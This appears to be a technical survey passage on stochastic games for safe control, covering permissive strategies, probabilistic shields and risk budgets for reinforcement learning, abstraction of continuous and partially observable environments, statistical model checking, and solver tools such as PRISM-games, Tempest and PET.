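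Penalties measure how restrictive a permissive strategy is. The engineer assigns each action a penalty for blocking it, which is higher for actions that are more important to keep. A static penalty adds up the penalties of all blocked actions. A dynamic penalty is the worst-case expected total along a run, so blocking an action in a state that play rarely reaches adds little to the total. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot has to cross a small grid in at most five moves on average while a second robot may get in its way. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5. The best permissive strategy allows both routes and blocks only one action, a move north. If the limit is raised to 16 moves, the best strategy blocks nothing.

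A permissive strategy can also choose at random which actions to allow. In the corridor game, it could allow both actions with probability 15/17 on each visit to s0 and only the detour otherwise. The worst case is then exactly 0.864, and the strategy blocks the corridor on about one visit in eight instead of always. There may be no best randomized strategy. For example, if the robot can also wait at s0, blocking the waiting action with any positive probability eventually gets the robot moving. The static penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, but it can't reach 0, because a strategy that never blocks waiting lets the robot wait forever.

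### Finding the least restrictive one

For the corridor game, let d and c be 1 if the strategy allows the detour and the corridor, and 0 if it blocks them. With a penalty of 1 for each blocked action, the problem is to minimize

(1 − d) + (1 − c) − v0

subject to

v0 ≥ 0.864 and d + c ≥ 1

v0 ≤ 0.9 + (1 − d)

v0 ≤ v1 + (1 − c)

v1 ≤ 0.95 and v1 ≤ 0.6 + 0.3v0

Blocking an action adds 1 to the right side of its constraint, so the constraint has no effect. If d and c are both 1, the constraints force v0 down to 0.857, which is too low. The solution is d = 1, c = 0 and v0 = 0.9, with a penalty of 1. The term −v0 only breaks ties between equally permissive strategies. In games where play can cycle, further variables rule out false solutions, much as ranks do in the certificates for lower bounds.

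This is a mixed-integer linear programme, because some variables must be whole numbers. Dräger and colleagues prove that deciding whether a permissive strategy exists within a given penalty is NP-hard. They encode the knapsack problem with penalties as weights and rewards as values. The proof uses only MDPs, so the problem is hard even without an opponent, although finding a single best strategy for an MDP takes polynomial time. Commercial solvers find solutions that improve as they run, and stopping one early still gives a sound strategy, though perhaps not the least restrictive.

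The table compares the time for one ordinary strategy with the time for an optimal permissive strategy without randomness, using the solver Gurobi.

| Model | States | One strategy (s) | Permissive strategy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 34,953 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Stock-monitoring app | 23,137 | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Local energy grid | 62,245 | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Futures investor | 21,593 | 2.20 | 208.95 |
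| Team formation | 96,666 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

The number of controller actions matters as well as the number of states, because each action adds an integer variable. CPLEX, the other solver, sometimes reported a solution as optimal when it wasn't. Randomised strategies were harder to compute. For a 481-state version of the app, the solver reached the five-minute limit with penalties of 12.27, 9.12 and 17.18 as the allowed probabilities became finer, compared with 19.13 without randomness.

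The results can be useful on their own. In the app, the strategy always allows at least two data sources, in case one fails. The investor can secure 90% of the best expected profit by buying shares immediately, whatever they do later.

### Shields judge one action at a time

A shield is a run-time filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one with their tool Tempest:

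1. Model the safety-relevant part of the environment as an MDP or a stochastic game.
2. For every state and action, compute the risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes this action and then plays as safely as possible, while the environment does its worst.
3. Allow the actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold.

For games, the tool uses the bounded value iteration of Eisentraut and colleagues, so stopping the iteration early can't make an action look safer than it is. It computes the values once, before the controller starts learning or working, and at run time the shield only looks them up.

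A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so a learning algorithm must be able to accept that list. A post-shield lets the controller choose first and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action, such as braking. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the controller may learn from the results of actions it didn't choose.

The threshold can be absolute, such as a risk of at most 0.05. If no action in a state meets it, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky ones. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's, counting risk only over a limited number of future steps.

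A shield with a relative threshold compares each action with the safest one, so at least one action always passes. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the smallest possible risk, so δ = 1 keeps only the safest actions and δ = 0 blocks nothing. With δ = 1/2 and a smallest possible risk of 10%, an action with a risk of 20% passes. If the smallest possible risk is 0, the shield blocks every action with any risk whenever δ is above 0.

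### Why local thresholds don't add up

Suppose a shield applies a relative threshold of 0.96 to the robot's chance of success. At s0, it allows an action if the robot can still succeed with probability at least 0.864 by playing its best afterwards. That probability is 0.9 for the detour and 0.87 for the corridor, so the shield allows both. If the person blocks and the robot returns to s0, the shield makes the same comparison and allows the corridor again. A robot that always takes the corridor therefore follows the shield's rule but succeeds with probability only 0.857, which is below 0.864.

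The value 0.87 is correct for a robot that enters the corridor once and then takes the detour, but the shield never forces the robot to take the detour. An absolute threshold has the same flaw. If the limit on the risk of failure is 0.136, the shield allows both the detour (0.1) and the corridor (0.13), but a robot that always uses the corridor fails with probability 0.143.

The gap is small here because a blocked attempt usually ends the run. Suppose instead that blocking leads to the goal with probability 0.06, to a crash with probability 0.04 and back to s0 with probability 0.9. One attempt followed by the detour succeeds with probability 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87, so the shield allows the attempt every time. But a robot that keeps trying succeeds with probability only 0.6.

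Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold against any environment. For thresholds above 0, this holds for any single allowed action followed by the safest play, but not for a whole run of allowed actions.

The failure can occur without repeated visits to one state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller faces two optional hazards and one unavoidable hazard, each with a 10% chance of disaster. Accepting one optional hazard gives a total risk of 0.19, and accepting both gives 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, a local shield allows both, because it evaluates each as if the controller avoided the other.

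A better local rule can't fully repair this. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose a fair coin sends the controller to room 1 or room 2, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. When a controller chooses the fatal action in room 1, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room 2.

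### Spending a budget of risk

One remedy is to track the extra risk the robot takes during a run. The robot's budget is 0.036, the difference between the limit of 0.136 and its smallest possible risk of 0.1. If the person always blocks, the first trip into the corridor uses 0.13 − 0.1 = 0.03. The robot returns to s0 with probability 0.3, so a second trip would use another 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009. The total of 0.039 would exceed the budget, so the shield makes the robot take the detour. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.87, as required. It could also choose the corridor on its second visit to s0 with probability 2/3, which would use up the budget exactly.

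This works because the robot has another choice after only one outcome of a trip. With the two rooms, the tally in each room does not include the risk taken in the other. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield and a pessimistic one. The optimistic shield evaluates the unseen branches as if the controller acted as safely as possible there, and the pessimistic shield evaluates them as if it acted as dangerously as possible. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe controller, but it allows the fatal action in both rooms. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the limit holds, but it allows the fatal action in neither room.

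Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the controller divide its budget before it knows which branch it will enter. Their shield is for robust MDPs, and it obeys two rules:

- Each possible next state gets a budget at least as large as the smallest possible risk from there, and an unsafe state gets 1.
- The average of these budgets, under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, is at most the current budget.

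The corridor game fits this scheme because it is equivalent to a robust MDP. The robot starts with a risk budget of 0.136. If it enters the corridor and the person blocks, it crashes with probability 0.1 and returns with probability 0.3, so its budget y on return must satisfy 0.1 + 0.3y ≤ 0.136. This gives y ≤ 0.12, which is enough for the detour. To enter again with probability 1, the robot would need 0.1 + 0.3y ≤ 0.12, where y is now its budget on the next return, so y could be at most 0.067. The smallest possible risk at s0 is 0.1, so the robot cannot enter again with probability 1.

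Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller that follows the rules stays within the limit. Conversely, if the smallest risks are exact and the shield sees the full state, the shield allows an equivalent of every safe strategy. This doesn't contradict the result of Heck and colleagues, because the controller now supplies the missing information. In the example with two rooms, it must specify in advance which room gets the budget. This makes the learning problem larger, since the controller must choose budgets as well as actions and the remaining budget becomes part of the state.

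Earlier work used related constructions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the state in a similar way for MDPs whose safety-relevant probabilities are known, and guarantees safety during and after learning. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the system has learned to estimate the risk of its backup behaviour, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

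Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a version of Pacman. They learned ranges for the transition probabilities using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with 95% overall confidence. With too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no strategy met the safety limit in the worst case, so no shield could be built. At every sample size where one could be built, shields based on these ranges met the limit. Shields based on single estimates often earned higher rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds, so the experiments reliably show large violations, but the evidence that shields meet the limit to within a few percentage points is the proof.

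### Checking the whole set of allowed choices

Heck and colleagues also build shields by checking the allowed choices together, which is the principle behind permissive strategies. The shield starts with only the safest actions. It then considers other choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, for instance from a log of past runs. It adds a choice only if the worst risk that any controller could run, using that choice and those already allowed, stays within the limit. In the example with two rooms, it accepts the fatal action in whichever room comes first in the log and rejects it in the other. A useless choice early in the log can therefore use up risk that a useful one needed.

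The comparison of the shields used four MDPs with 15 to about 87,000 states. The table gives results for two of them, with a controller trained only for reward. "Allowed" is the share of the controller's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 0.2: risk | Allowed | Power management, limit 0.01: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
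| Only the safest actions | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 77.1% |
| Local threshold | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.010 | 79.2% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.010 | 79.0% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 23.9% | 0.009 | 79.4% |

The local threshold had no effect on these two models, though it came close to the safest-actions shield in other tests. Memory made a large difference for the drone and almost none for power management. The constructed shields can also interfere needlessly. A cautious drone controller had a risk of 0.014 without any shield, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the shield built from a log left only 85.5% of its choices unchanged.

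The slowest of these shields, which Heck and colleagues updated while the system ran, still handled about 700 decisions per second on the drone model, compared with 2,700 for the safest-actions shield. None of the shields added more than 500 megabytes of memory. In most tests, the share of allowed choices was close to its final value after about 40,000 construction steps.

### When the limit is zero

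Risk does not add up over time if the controller must avoid the bad states with probability 1, because each allowed action then carries no risk. The solver finds all the states from which the controller can stay safe for certain, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside this set. Each state in the set has at least one such action, so the controller always has an allowed move. Heck and colleagues restate the classical result that this shield keeps every controller in an MDP safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. The same argument works for turn-based games because the environment's moves can be treated as further possible outcomes.

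If the crash is the only bad state in the corridor game, the shield allows the detour and blocks the corridor, where a crash is possible whatever the person does. For the shield to work, the controller has to start inside the safe set. The requirement also has to be a safety objective, because the shield allows a robot to wait forever and deliver nothing. Finally, the model must include every outcome that can occur, though the exact probabilities don't matter. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone can't prove a transition impossible, so the engineer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each.

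Pranger and Könighofer tested a zero threshold in a grid where the controller had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without a shield, the learner never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of catches kept rising. They also tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in an environment with slippery tiles next to lava and no adversary. With either shield, the learner earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

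A risk limit of zero can be very restrictive when small risks are everywhere. In a slippery corridor that Heck and colleagues modelled, this limit left only 2% of a reward-seeking controller's choices unchanged. Accepting a risk of 0.1 and building the shield from a log raised that share to 20%.

### Shields that change, and shields for several agents

A shield can also use observations made after deployment. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) updates an abstract model of the environment during operation and recomputes the shield from it, with urban traffic control as the example. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models other agents' moves as random. Once the system observes an actual move, it can recompute the shield without that uncertainty if there is time before the next decision.

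Heck and colleagues prove that adding permissions to a shield during a run can let an unsafe controller through, even if every version of the shield is safe. In the example with two rooms, such a shield would allow the fatal action in room 1 on runs that go there and in room 2 on the others, so the controller would die every time. Their method therefore updates the shield only between runs.

With several agents, a single shield for the whole system runs into state explosion, while separate shields lack the information needed for coordination. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee contracts like those for system components. If robot 1's shield guarantees that it enters the corridor only in even minutes, robot 2's shield can assume this and let robot 2 enter in odd minutes. The robots don't need to communicate while running,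 and no risks accumulate because the guarantee is absolute. The engineer has to supply the contracts, and each agent may rely only on agents earlier in a fixed order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for sets of local obligations that together imply the global requirement. The agents then learn which of these verified sets brings the highest reward.

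## How are continuous, learned or partly hidden environments turned into games?

A shield or strategy that looks up the current state in a table needs a finite table. The solver that fills the table needs every transition probability, and the controller needs to identify the current state. But a real robot's position and battery charge vary continuously, its success rates must be estimated from tests, and its camera sometimes mislabels objects. Engineers handle these three problems in much the same way, by letting the opponent in the game choose whatever the model does not specify.

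### Cells in place of points

Suppose a robot with battery charge x, between 0 and 1, chooses between two routes. The short route succeeds with probability 0.87 at any charge, and the long one succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2x. At x = 0.6 the long route is better, with a success probability of 0.92. A solver can't list every possible charge, so the modeller divides the range of charges into cells and treats each cell as one state. After the robot picks a route, an added opponent chooses where in the cell the charge lies.

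With a single cell from 0 to 1, the opponent answers the long route with x = 0, so the robot takes the short route and the value is 0.87. The real robot can do at least this well, because its true charge is one of the points the opponent could have picked. For an upper bound, the added player helps the robot instead and picks x = 1, which gives a value of 1. Splitting the cells brings the two bounds closer together:

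| Number of cells | Cell that contains 0.6 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.925 |

Some cells need no further splitting. In the cell from 0 to 0.25, the long route is never better than 0.85, so both bounds are 0.87. The strategy that achieves the lower bound depends only on the cell, so a robot with a crude battery gauge can follow it.

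*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains why this construction needs two players. The original model already contains choices (which route), and the cells add others (which point). If one player makes both, the analysis shows only that the success probability lies between 0.8 and 1 on any route. With separate players, each of whom can maximize or minimize, the solver can compute four numbers, the "extremal game values" of *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011). In the one-cell example, these values bound the success probability between 0.87 and 1 for the better route and between 0.8 and 0.87 for the worse one.

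Storm automates the loop for large MDPs. It solves the game, returns the bounds if they are close enough, and otherwise splits the cells and starts again. It builds each game directly from the program that describes the model, so it can handle models with too many states to store, including infinite ones.

Cells that are too large can hide progress. Suppose a robot drives 0.4 metres per step along a three-metre corridor, which the modeller has divided into one-metre cells. From 0.1 metres it moves to 0.5 metres, still in the first cell. The opponent may pick a new position in the cell at every step, so it can keep the robot there forever, and the lower bound on the probability of arriving is 0. The real robot arrives after eight steps. With cells of 0.3 metres, every step leaves the current cell and the lower bound is 1.

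When the motion is random, the system may be certain to stay in a cell if it starts at one point, but have some probability of leaving if it starts at another. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) makes the opponent commit to one of these possibilities, so the system either stays for good or eventually leaves. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) uses polytopes, regions with flat sides, as cells. The controller picks an action that might lead to, say, cells 1, 2 and 5. The opponent decides which of these are possible, say 1 and 2, and a fair coin picks between them. The true odds don't matter there, because the controller has to succeed with probability 1.

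The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. A vehicle with two position and two speed coordinates, each divided into 50 intervals, has 6.25 million cells. Parker considers turn-based games with up to ten million states easy to solve, but adding a second such vehicle raises the number of cells to about 39 trillion.

### Probabilities estimated from tests

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first algorithm with statistical guarantees for turn-based games whose probabilities are unknown. The algorithm can learn about the system only by running it, trying actions and counting the next states it observes. Its result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the interval it returns contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user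 chooses the error allowance δ.

The counts become bounds through Hoeffding's inequality. If an outcome occurs in k of n trials, its true probability is at least k/n − c with confidence 1 − δ, where

c = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), so n = ln(1/δ) / 2c²

For c = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this gives 461 trials. If the robot's detour succeeds in 415 of 461 test runs, the engineer can be 90% confident that its true success rate is at least 0.85. Bounding the rate both above and below, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold, takes 600 trials. Reducing c to 0.01 raises the 461 trials to 11,513, because the number of trials is proportional to 1/c². Showing that the detour's true success rate is above 6/7, its break-even point in the corridor game, takes about 627 runs if 90% of them succeed.

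One wrong estimate can spoil the result, so Ashok and colleagues divide δ among all the transitions in the game. The algorithm also needs a lower bound p_min on the transition probabilities, because it limits each action to at most 1/p_min outcomes. In the corridor game, p_min is 0.05 and there are four actions, so each transition's share of δ is 0.1 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.00125. The same precision then takes 1,337 trials per action. With a million actions and a p_min of 0.01, it takes 4,145 trials per action, about three times as many, and over four billion in total.

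The lower estimates for an action's outcomes add up to less than 1. The algorithm assumes that the missing probability leads to certain failure when it computes the lower bound on the value, and to certain success when it computes the upper bound. In the paper's example, an action succeeds or fails with equal probability, and five trials give one success and four failures. With δ = 0.1, c is 0.48, so the lower estimate for failure is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the upper bound falls to 0.68. The lower bound stays at 0. After 500 trials, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

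In an end component, the solver may lower its estimates to the best exit only if it has found every exit. An exit with probability at least p_min goes unseen in m trials with probability at most (1 − p_min)^m. With the numbers for the corridor game, 131 trials of an action are enough to rule out a hidden exit. If the engineer knows how many outcomes each action has, the algorithm doesn't need this test, and it can also replace "certain failure" and "certain success" with the worst and best of the known next states.

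This extra knowledge made a large difference in the experiments, which ran for 30 minutes per model with δ divided as above. The table shows the final interval width for the games.

| Game | States | Number of outcomes known | Number of outcomes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective decisions by sensors | 1,240 | 0 | 0.859 |
| Cloud computing | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |
| Team formation | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |
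| Energy management, first property | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| Energy management, second property | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |

An interval of width 1 gives no information. The width fell below 0.1 in all 16 tests (11 of them on MDPs) when the number of outcomes was known, and in six when it wasn't. The best earlier algorithm for MDPs would have needed more than 10^3,800 simulated steps before its first update on a model the size of the sensor game.

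For their guarantee, Ashok and colleagues assume that the tester can choose the opponent's actions, or that the opponent plays fairly during the tests. If a person always yields during tests and starts blocking after deployment, the tests provide no data about blocking. In the corridor example, the engineer would have to ask a colleague to block the robot more than a thousand times. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) cites a 2022 successor by Agarwal and colleagues that gives PAC guarantees for long-run averages, but only for MDPs.

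### Neural networks as sensors

Many robots perceive their surroundings through a neural network, which may put the boundary between "clear" and "blocked" in odd places. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) includes the network in the model. Each player has a classifier that maps the continuous environment to one of finitely many percepts, such as a grid square, and ordinary rules describe everything else.

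The solver can handle the network exactly if it uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output either 0 or a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a network is linear on each side of flat boundaries, so the inputs with the same label form polytopes. The solver starts from these regions and splits them until all points in a region have the same rewards and lead to the same regions. It then solves one matrix game per region. All points in a region have the same value, so no opponent has to choose among them. The method requires rewards that are constant on each region and piecewise linear motion, so that polytopes stay polytopes.

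Yan and colleagues tested the method on two cars looking for parking spaces in a square area, with a simple linear classifier as the sensor. Their prototype took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, and ended with about 8,000 regions. It stopped when the estimates had nearly stopped changing, which gives no error bound. In a region where a crash was unavoidable, the computed strategy drove away from the parking space to delay the crash, because discounted rewards make a later crash count for less. An engineer who wants to limit the probability of a crash should specify that limit directly.

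A more serious gap in this model for robotics is that both players see the full state. The computed strategy may therefore use the other car's exact position, which a robot with only its percepts doesn't know.

### An opponent who sees more than the controller

In a one-sided partially observable game, the controller acts only on its observations, while the opponent sees everything. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) defines the opponent as uncertain only about the action the controller is about to take. Assuming a fully informed opponent is safe for the same reason as letting the opponent see the controller's move first, and it makes the game easier to solve. If both players have private information, each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. A fully informed opponent can work out the controller's belief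 and has no hidden state to guess.

A belief is a probability distribution over the states that the controller can't tell apart. In the cleaning crew example, a wet floor cuts the chance of a safe crossing from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the robot has to cross only one of the two wings and believes with probability b that the north wing is the wet one. Crossing the north wing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2b, and crossing the south wing succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2b. The value is the larger of the two, which is 1 when the robot is certain which wing is wet and 0.9 at b = 0.5.

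Each plan corresponds to a straight line over the beliefs, and the value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. The plans found so far therefore give a lower bound. The value between two beliefs can't lie above the straight line that joins their values, which gives an upper bound. At b = 0.25, the plan "north" gives a lower bound of 0.95. The values at b = 0 and b = 1 give an upper bound of 1, and also solving the game at b = 0.5 lowers this to 0.95, so the bounds meet. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) uses both bounds and focuses on beliefs where the gap between them is still large.

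*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) extends HSVI to continuous environments with neural sensors. In its pursuit game, a pursuer tries to enter the same square of a 3 × 3 grid as an evader. The pursuer learns its own square from a network with one hidden layer of 14 units and never sees the evader. Each capture earns 100 points, discounted over time. In a second game, a car approaches a crossing, and a network trained on video data classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross.

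| Game | Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 120 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 120 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.7 | 620.5 | 666.7 | 120 |

These bounds are valid whenever the computation stops, but they are wide, and the problems are tiny. Only one run, for a pursuer with a coarser network, finished before its time limit, and it took three minutes.

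The strategies show how poor perception hurts performance. The coarser network sometimes reported the wrong square, so the pursuer moved in the wrong direction, and the evader hid in squares the pursuer would never visit. In the car game, the solver often found safe strategies when the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early. From one starting point where recognition came late, the solver found no strategy that was always safe.

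*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) computes strategies for one-sided games while the system runs. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) applies these games to a controller that has limited sensors and isn't told which of several candidate models is true, and looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result.

### Why hidden states make some questions undecidable

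An MDP whose player receives only observations of the state is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Yan and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that key problems about POMDPs are undecidable, even without an opponent. One such problem is whether any strategy reaches the target with probability above a given threshold.

The proof uses the fact that a small model with coin tosses can check a computation of any length. The controller sees nothing and must write out a terminating run of a program, step by step. The program's counters can grow without limit, so a finite model can't store them, but it can compare them using coin tosses. The probability of n heads in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which equals 2⁻ᵐ only if n = m. The controller can't see the tosses and adapt its text to them, so it passes the checks with high probability only if it writes a genuine run. Such a run exists only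 if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

In a fully observed turn-based game, an algorithm could in principle try every lookup table from states to actions, since there are finitely many. With hidden states, the best action may depend on the whole history of observations, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every model.

A deadline makes the question decidable because the number of possible histories is finite, though still huge. A player with two actions and two possible observations per step has about a million histories after 10 steps and about 10^60 after 100. Discounting also helps because an approximate solver can ignore distant rewards, which barely count. But neither a deadline nor discounting solves the original problem of reaching a target eventually.

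### When both sides see only part of the state

*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) singles out two much easier classes of partially observable games, those in which both players see the state and those in which all actions and observations are public. For the general case, solvers use a hypothetical planner who knows both players' strategies but does not see the run. The planner tracks the probability of every combination of hidden state and private histories. Value iteration works on these distributions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

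*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) samples such distributions and computes values only there, which is called point-based value iteration (PBVI). *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) instead keeps one strategy per player. Each round computes an improvement for both players at the situations their current strategies lead to, and mixes part of it into the old strategies.

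Escudie and colleagues compared the two methods with CFR+, a technique used in poker programs, on standard games with only a few hidden states. The table gives the exploitability of the final strategies, which is how much players could gain by replying optimally to them.

| Game | Steps | Value | Policy iteration | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared radio channel | 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | out of time | 0.2 |
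| Matching pennies | 50 | 10 | 0 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | out of time | 2 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

On the radio channel, policy iteration took about a fifth as long as CFR+. A version of HSVI for these games ran out of time beyond three steps on three of the four games. The exploitability figures are approximations, so they aren't the sound bounds that a safety argument needs. The estimated loss is also large for the recycling robots over 100 steps, at about 14% of the value.

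An engineer who only needs to check an existing controller with finite memory can avoid most of this difficulty, though searching for the best controller is still hard. As in fully observed games, building the controller into the model leaves an MDP that sound methods can solve. Each state of this MDP pairs a game state with a memory state, and the opponent may see both.

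## Which tools solve stochastic games, and how large can the models be?

PRISM-games is the tool with the widest range. It extends PRISM, a model checker for Markov chains and MDPs, to stochastic games. The first version, which Parker and his co-authors presented in 2013, handled turn-based games and rPATL formulas. Version 2 (2016) added support for checking several objectives at once, Pareto sets and the contract method for splitting a system into components. Version 3 (2020) added concurrent games, Nash equilibria and timed games, in which clocks measure how long the players wait. To solve a timed game, the tool replaces the clocks with whole-number counters and solves the resulting turn-based game.

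PRISM-games is open source, and its download page lists version 3.2.1, released in January 2024, as current. Parker keeps the compositional functions, which solve a system component by component, in a separate branch of the code.

### The corridor game as a program

A PRISM-games model consists of modules with variables and commands. Each command has an action name in square brackets, a condition, and a list of probabilities with the resulting changes. A prime marks a variable's new value. The corridor game needs one module and one variable:

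```
smg

player robot  [detour], [corridor], [stop] endplayer
player person [yield], [block] endplayer

module delivery
  // 0 = s0, 1 = corridor, 2 = goal, 3 = failure, 4 = crash
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [detour]   s=0  -> 0.9 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=3);
  [corridor] s=0  -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [yield]    s=1  -> 0.95 : (s'=2) + 0.05 : (s'=4);
  [block]    s=1  -> 0.6 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=4) + 0.3 : (s'=0);
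  [stop]     s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=2;
label "end"  = s>=2;

rewards "minutes"
  [detour]   true : 6;
  [corridor] true : 2;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a turn-based game. From the two player lines, the tool works out who chooses in each state, and it rejects the model if both players have actions in the same state. The `stop` action does nothing, but every state needs at least one action. The program expands into a game with 5 states and 11 transitions, and the queries should give these answers:

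| Query | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| `<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | 0.9 |
| `<<robot>> P>=0.95 [ F "goal" ]` | false |
| `<<robot,person>> Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | 0.95 |
| `<<robot>> R{"minutes"}min=? [ F "end" ]` | about 2.857 |

The user can also export the strategy, which for the first query is to take the detour.

Short programs can describe large games. In a 2018 overview of the tool, Parker and his co-authors model three robots on a grid with six squares. They write out the first robot's module and copy it for the other two by renaming its variables and actions. A scheduler lets the robots move in turn, so the game has at most 6³ × 3 = 648 states. With ten robots, the program would be only a few dozen lines longer, but the game could have about 600 million states.

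In concurrent models, each player owns whole modules, and a command labelled with a list of actions, such as `[north1,south2]`, applies only when the players choose that combination. Parker describes the language as simple and low-level, without functions or control flow, but says other tools can translate richer languages into it.

### Other tools

Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, presented a solver that builds on the model checker Storm and reads the PRISM-games language. It computes shields as well as strategies, and the user requests a shield by putting a prefix before an ordinary query:

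⟨PreSafety, γ=0.9⟩ ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ Pmax=? [G≤14 ¬crash]

The resulting shield allows an action if the controller can then avoid a crash for 14 steps with probability at least 0.9.

For long-run averages, PRISM-games keeps Basset and colleagues' requirement that the controller can reach every part of the game where play could settle. Tempest doesn't have this requirement, which many models fail to meet. Pranger and colleagues got an error when they tried to compute a delivery controller for a warehouse robot with PRISM-games 3.0. Their warehouse models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states.

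In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) extended the Partial Exploration Tool (PET) from MDPs to turn-based games. The new version, PET 2, computes lower and upper bounds for reachability, safety and long-run averages, and it has no settings, so a user can't switch the bounds off by accident. It doesn't handle total rewards, such as the time to finish a delivery. They report that PET 2 outperformed PRISM-games and Tempest, and that both returned some wrong results. They gave each run one core of an AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor, 8 GB of memory and 60 seconds, so the comparison is weak evidence about games that take hours. Tempest has changed since then, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe it as using bounded value iteration for games.

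A proof that an algorithm is correct doesn't rule out mistakes in its implementation. While extending PET, Meggendorfer and Weininger fixed a bug in the first version's computation of long-run averages. They also found an error in the published rule that an earlier simulation-based method used to choose which states to explore.

GIST, from 2010, answers the narrower question of whether the controller in a turn-based game can satisfy a condition on endless behaviour with probability 1. If it can't, GIST looks for an assumption about the environment under which the controller could. Uppaal Stratego, from 2015, works on timed games with costs and combines model checking with learning from simulated runs. Learning can find good strategies for models that are too large to solve, but it gives no proved bound on how far those strategies are from the best.

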